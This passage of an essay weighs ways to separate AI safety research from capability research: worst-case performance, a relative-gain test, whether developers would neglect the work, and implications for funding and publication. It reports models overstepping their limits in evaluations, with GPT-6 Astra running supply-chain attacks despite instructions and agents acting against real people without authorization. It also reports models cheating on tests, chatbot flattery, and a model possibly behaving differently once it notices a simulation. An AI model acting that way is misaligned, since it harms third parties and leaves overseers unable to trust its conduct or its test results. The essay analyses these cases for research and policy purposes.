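In a later test of more harmful behavior, AISI ran OpenAI models in simulations and recorded whether they took seriously harmful actions outside the scope of their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's rate corresponds to 0.5 nines and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 1.2.

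Those rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use. AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such actions, and it said its main limitation was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Ambiguous instructions explain only some of the behavior, because AISI rewrote them to state the permitted scope exactly and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally acted outside it.

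OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both results could be accurate, because a model can respect a clearly marked target in one kind of task and overstep in another. A single rate of misconduct therefore can't describe how such a model behaves across tasks.

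More capable models don't always misbehave more, either. Across the five models in its July study, AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and it thinks training methods have a large influence. GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one test, but that doesn't establish a trend.

Someone defending the word "worst-case" could say that misconduct is rare across the full range of use and common only in situations that bring it out. Some evidence supports this. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used Claude to search for others in 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. By contrast, AISI found that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

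But this defense makes the classification of research depend on which tasks people average over. Suppose a researcher cuts harmful behavior in AISI's simulations from 29% of runs to 1%. This is a large improvement in average performance on those simulations, but it may be too small to detect in an average over everything the model does. Almost anyone would call the work safety research in both cases, because the behavior it reduces is harmful, however often it occurs.

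### Whether obeying the rules is part of the task

A defender of the nines objection can answer that following instructions is part of doing the task. If the manager's instructions include the $10,000 limit, an agent that splits a bill to avoid it has failed at the task, just as it would have by misreading a digit. On this view, misconduct is a kind of unreliability, and research that prevents it makes the agent more capable.

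The reply is convincing where the rules are explicit. OpenAI says the prompt in the evaluation with 10 bad runs named the networks that were in scope and listed several systems that were not. METR usually scores a cheating run as a failure, which fits the same reasoning. The reply is clearly right for an employer deciding whether to use an agent, since a bookkeeper who ignores spending limits is unfit for the job even if her arithmetic is good.

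But she is unfit because of what she is willing to do, not because of her arithmetic. Leveson's distinction between requirements and constraints is useful here. Requirements come from an organization's mission, such as producing chemicals, while constraints limit the acceptable ways of carrying out that mission, such as not poisoning the neighbors. Leveson grants that safety is sometimes part of the mission, as in air traffic control. In other cases, the mission and the constraints can conflict, and the surest way to satisfy a constraint may be not to operate the plant at all. An invoice agent that never pays anything will never exceed its spending limit, but it isn't highly capable.

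Counting constraints as part of the task also leads to strange comparisons. In a different AISI test, models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. It is more natural to say that GPT-6 Astra had more ability and used it in ways it shouldn't have in the simulations where it overstepped more often. If obedience counted as a skill, we would have to say instead that GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol on this network and less capable in those simulations.

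No one can write down every constraint. A manager who sets a payment limit won't think to forbid bribing the clerk, borrowing another employee's password or delaying the payroll to free up cash. A good agent avoids these without being told. If the task implicitly includes everything a reasonable person would want, then any improvement in an agent's conduct raises its capability by definition, and the claim that safety research is capability research gives no information about the research.

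The reply fails completely when the instructions themselves are harmful. If a criminal clearly instructs an agent to empty the bank account of a stranger, who had no say in the instructions, the agent succeeds at the task by doing exactly that. Training the agent to refuse makes it safer but lowers its success rate on what its user asked for.

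## How well the line sorts actual research

A line between safety and capability research has to sort many kinds of project besides refusal training. People still propose the worst-case criterion as that line. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) restates the criterion and adds a second contrast, between showing what a system can do and showing what nobody can make it do. A study may count as safety research by one of these contrasts and as capability research by the other.

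If "worst case" means tail performance, a project is safety research when it mainly makes rare, seriously harmful failures less frequent or less severe, and capability research when it mainly improves performance on typical inputs.

### Verdicts on five kinds of project

A shop's hypothetical customer-service agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task, so its chance of handling the same request correctly eight times in a row (pass^8) is only 17%. Engineers then make it consistent, so that it always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth. This raises pass^8 to 80% but leaves average performance unchanged. The work isn't capability research, because average performance hasn't improved, or safety research, because a mishandled shoe exchange isn't a catastrophe. Leaving it unclassified seems wrong, since most engineers would say the agent had become better at its job,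 and Ngo would probably call the work applications research. A looser reading, in which any work on unreliability counts as worst-case work, would make it safety research, which seems worse.

Adversarial training of an image classifier looks like a much clearer case. The usual recipe adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

E[ max L(θ, x + δ) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ below a set size

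In adversarial training on pictures, an attacker looks for the most damaging small change to each picture, and the developer minimizes the average of these worst-case losses. The result can leave a few pictures completely vulnerable if that makes the rest more robust. Under the worst-case criterion, this is safety research. That seems right for a program that reads road signs but doubtful for one that sorts holiday photos, where a successful attack hurts nobody. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo notes that the standard examples of adversarial attacks used to be misclassified pictures and now include jailbreaks. He expects future attacks to make models actively try to cause harm. Research on holiday photos could still help with those attacks if its methods carry over, but nobody can tell from the project alone whether they will.

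Proofs about a controller fit the criterion best. Engineers might prove that the program running a dam's floodgates never releases water faster than the river below can carry it. The proof covers every input, so it deals with the worst case in the strict sense, and calling it safety research seems right. But a proof that the controller always responds within ten milliseconds also covers every input, and a manufacturer might want it only to advertise a faster product. A proof also holds only under the conditions the engineers assumed, such as accurate water-level sensors.

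The line classifies training on human preferences as capability research, because it raises the ratings that people give to typical answers. The commercial history of RLHF supports that classification, but researchers usually describe the field differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, is about improving human feedback. Robustness, the only group defined by worst-case performance, has ten. The feedback group includes scalable oversight, where an unnoticed error could be serious. So the classification seems right for training a chatbot to give answers people like, but wrong for at least some of the research that grew out of it.

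Interpretability researchers often study ordinary behavior, such as how a model adds two numbers. This work doesn't prevent a particular failure or raise a score, so the worst-case criterion doesn't place it on either side of the line, and Ngo needed his other criterion to count it as alignment research. People who know the work well disagree about its value. Ngo thinks that Chris Olah has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, while one person who replied to him finds Olah's work interesting but almost irrelevant to alignment. A better definition of the worst case wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what the research will lead to.

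### Small harms that add up

Chatbots often praise a weak business plan or agree with a mistaken opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained about excessive flattery. Flattery is typical behavior, and one instance seldom does much damage, so research on reducing it isn't safety research by the worst-case criterion.

That verdict seems wrong when you add up the harm. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, one in ten contains flattery, and each of those does one cent of harm on average, mostly by leading people to make slightly worse decisions. That comes to $365 million a year. A failure that costs $100 million and happens once in 100 billion conversations also costs $365 million a year on average. Someone who wants to reduce expected harm has equal reason to work on either problem.

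The damage from common behavior may also be more than a sum of small losses. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes two gradual processes among the ways AI could permanently damage humanity's prospects. In one, misinformation and persuasive AI systems make people reason less well. In the other, people hand over so many tasks to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. Either process could happen without a single conversation that anyone would call a catastrophic failure, so a test that examined conversations one at a time could report a zero probability of catastrophe throughout.

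A defender of the criterion can answer by counting a chatbot's whole deployment over ten years as one "case". A society where people have forgotten how to think for themselves would then be a very bad case, and research to prevent it would be worst-case research. This brings gradual harms back into safety. But nobody can run thousands of ten-year deployments to see how often they end badly, so the criterion loses the connection to measurable failure rates that made it attractive.

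The criterion identifies a real difference in method. Flattery is common, so researchers can collect thousands of examples in an afternoon and retrain the model on them. But users and raters often like flattery, so the training signal may be flawed. Collecting more examples with the same ratings won't help with that, and neither will searching for rare inputs.

### Rare successes in mathematics

The criterion also fails for some capability research, which is about the tail of performance rather than the average. A mathematician who needs one proof doesn't mind how many attempts fail, as long as she can recognize the one that works.

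Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of this kind on 1 September. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August and that he considered important and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none.

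Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

If these rates were each problem's true chance of success, the model would solve 3.2 problems on average by attempting each one once. It solved two problems on every attempt and five at least once, so the number it can solve depends on the measure. For mathematics the relevant figure is five. Problem 1, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, is probably his longest-standing open problem, and the model's successful attempts at it cost $405 and $1,384. The cheaper one came during the main run but exceeded the $300 limit, so it doesn't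 count towards the official score.

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and most of that money went to failed attempts. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom report that spending more produces more solutions, and they suggest that the main run's cost of roughly $10,000 per solution is modest for an important open problem.

Progress of this kind may barely change the average success rate. If a model had a 0.01% chance of solving each of 50 such problems, a hundred attempts at each would cost about $1.5 million and probably solve none. Raising the chance to 1% would increase the average by less than one percentage point, but the same number of attempts would solve about 32 problems, assuming the attempts were independent. That would be a large gain in capability. The 56 problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve could include some that it has a small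 chance of solving. Even if it had a 1% chance on every attempt, all 172 attempts would fail about 18% of the time.

For the same reason, published discoveries are a poor guide to capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026), a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of only 1–2% in January, with most successes on the easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Each correct proof is valuable however many attempts it took, but the list doesn't show how likely a model is to solve the next problem.

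Rare successes are enough only where checking takes little effort, as it does in Lean. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts meet for two days in October to grade written solutions. It deducted marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a blank rather than guess. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly for $36, and a more elaborate system built on it answered nine for $1,888. Successes are still valuable when experts have to check the solutions, but failures waste the reviewers' time.

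A defender of the line can object that "worst case" refers to harmful outcomes, and that a surprising proof is a best case. The objection is fair, so safety research can still be defined as work on worst-case performance. But capability research can't be defined only as work on average performance, because it can instead raise the best result in many attempts.

Even the corrected line won't sort methods neatly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for efficient ways to infer that a system has rare or suppressed capabilities, which may be hard to elicit in a laboratory. Developers can run a model a thousand times to find one proof or one working cyberattack. The procedure is the same, but the search for a cyberattack may be safety research because it shows what a patient criminal could get from the model.

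### Whether safety improves more than capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a different test, which would have researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety score and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks. The researchers would then have to show that safety improved more than it would have from the capability gain alone.

This rule can be written as a formula. Let c be a model's capability score, s its safety score, and f(c) the safety score that ordinary models have at that level of capability. If a method moves a model from c₀ and s₀ to c₁ and s₁, its relative gain is

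(s₁ − s₀) − (f(c₁) − f(c₀))

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea with anomaly detection, in which a model has to recognize inputs unlike those in its training data. More accurate image models are usually better at this. To take invented figures, suppose that each extra point of accuracy normally adds half a point of detection. A method that adds six points of accuracy and three of detection then has a relative gain of zero, while one that adds three points of detection without changing accuracy has a relative gain of three.

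Training on human preferences usually does badly on this test, because people prefer smarter models and so reward general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about particular tasks. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, which is a capability, and calibration and honesty, which are better targets for clearly improving safety.

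Reducing flattery should pass the relative test. A chatbot can stop praising bad plans without knowing more, and among the older models that Ren and colleagues compared, the more capable ones tended to repeat the user's opinion more often. The relative test therefore gives the answer most people would expect where the worst-case criterion fails. It also works better than the goal-based definition when a company trains the most powerful model yet in order to study its alignment. Whatever its motives, the company has greatly increased capability, so it would have to show an even larger improvement in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to such companies that many neglected safety problems don't need more capable models, and that other researchers will supply the capability anyway.

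However, the test depends heavily on its scores. In the example above, a method that lowered general capability by ten points without changing the safety score would have a relative gain of five, even though it only made the model worse. The baseline f also changes with the choice of models, as the benchmark correlations did. Studying how a model adds numbers changes neither score, so the test classifies that research no better than the worst-case criterion does.

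More fundamentally, both scores measure immediate effects. WebGPT might have looked like a moderate gain in truthfulness at the time, and no benchmark would have predicted ChatGPT. Earlier in the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves argue that not every project should have to reduce risk directly, because accidents often have diffuse causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to release products quickly. A project that improved a company's safety culture could be very valuable and have no score.

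### Whether developers would do the work anyway

Another way to sort research is by whether developers would do it without outside help, regardless of what it does to a model. On this view, work that companies will do for their own reasons needs no special category, however much it improves safety.

Delaney and colleagues examined three reasons for companies to do safety research. It can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Human feedback makes chatbots more useful and also protects reputations by making them less likely to offend people, so companies will pay for it. Making a customer-service agent consistent has even more obvious commercial value. Companies have mixed incentives to reduce everyday flattery. Complaints about GPT-4o gave OpenAI a reason to remove the most blatant kind, but a company has less reason to remove flattery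 that customers enjoy and don't notice.

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that had few or no papers and where they didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much. The first is the study of dangers that arise when AI systems interact. The second is building small models to misbehave so that researchers can test safety methods on them. The third is safety by design, which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave. It accounted for two of the 80 papers.

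How to classify research on proofs therefore depends on which developers one has in mind. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that many safety-critical systems already have to meet strict standards, and that engineers routinely assess how such systems could fail. A company that makes floodgate controllers may need to prove things about them before it can sell them, while a chatbot company doesn't, so similar mathematics could be routine in one industry and neglected in the other.

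The test's main weakness as a definition is that a new law could change how it classifies the same research. Neglect isn't evidence of value, since companies also ignore research because it is useless. Outsiders also can't easily see what companies are working on. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out unpublished research, which may be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers.

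The three tests give the following verdicts on the six projects. Some of the entries are rough judgments that better evidence could change.

| Project | Reduces rare, serious failures? | Improves safety more than capability? | Would developers neglect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a service agent consistent | No | Probably not | No |
| Adversarial training of an image classifier | Yes, if errors do harm | Yes | Where attacks cost them little |
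| Proofs about a controller | Yes | Yes | Not in regulated industries |
| Training on human preferences | Mostly not | Mostly not | No |
| Reducing everyday flattery | No | Probably | In part |
| Interpretability of typical behavior | No verdict | No verdict | Not at present |

The tests serve different purposes, so counting the votes in each row wouldn't produce a better line. An engineer choosing a method needs to know whether failures are rare and serious. Someone worried that capability is advancing too fast needs the relative test, and someone with a limited budget needs to know what others will pay for.

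### Describing, funding and publishing research

A fuzzy boundary is acceptable when the aim is only to describe a field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* acknowledges that there is no clear line between safety and capability research, and it puts papers that fit several categories in the best-fitting one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts papers by their main topic. Its definition of safety covers catastrophic risks, but also new ways to make language models produce less harmful content, however common that content is. It counts bias and fairness as ethics. Another researcher could reasonably draw these boundaries elsewhere, and readers can allow for that if they see the definitions.

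Totals are less reliable than categories. If a strict reader removed all 31 papers on human feedback from the count of 80, robustness would rise from about 13% of the papers to 20% without any new work on it. Data errors add to the uncertainty. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the study's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in mechanistic interpretability and mislabeled at least one paper.

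Funders need a firmer boundary because they have to accept or reject each application. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set out a $20 million program, run with two philanthropic funders, for research on AI systems that are safe in high-stakes settings. The program covered work on tail risks and excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. These rules nearly combine the worst-case criterion with the relative test. But the program also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proof about a floodgate controller could qualify but training a classifier to resist attackers could not, even though both are worst-case research.

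An exclusion like that isn't necessarily a mistake, because a funder may leave a subject to other programs. Funders can also tolerate some errors at the boundary. The program's smaller grants were worth up to $800,000, and a foundation that wastes one can choose better in the next round. Relabeling is a greater concern. If calling work "worst-case" helps applicants win grants, people who want to build better agents will describe their projects as preventing rare failures, often truthfully. The National Science Foundation partly guarded against this by requiring applicants to state a precise safety property and explain how they would test it.

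For deciding what to fund, asking whether developers would do the research anyway is at least as useful as the worst-case criterion. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, want governments and philanthropists to fund research that companies neglect. A funder could score each proposal on how neglected it is, its expected safety benefit and its likely effect on capability, without deciding whether it counts as safety research.

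The line between safety and capability is least helpful in decisions about publication, where mistakes are hardest to undo because nobody can take back a method once others have copied it. The Singapore Consensus describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, which suggests that even competitors could gain by sharing it, but adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Delaney and colleagues similarly consider mechanistic interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, but some research on adversarial robustness safer to keep private.

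Worst-case research may need more caution than average-case research, since a paper that shows how a system fails can also show a criminal how to make it fail. The reader who proposed the goal-based definition didn't mean it to govern publication, and generally favored publishing research of any kind, with perhaps a few exceptions, and thought companies should publish more than they do. The exceptions should depend on what someone could do with the result and how quickly others could defend themselves. A laboratory that discovers a general way around a competitor's safeguards has done safety research by almost any definition, but it should probably tell the competitor before anyone else.
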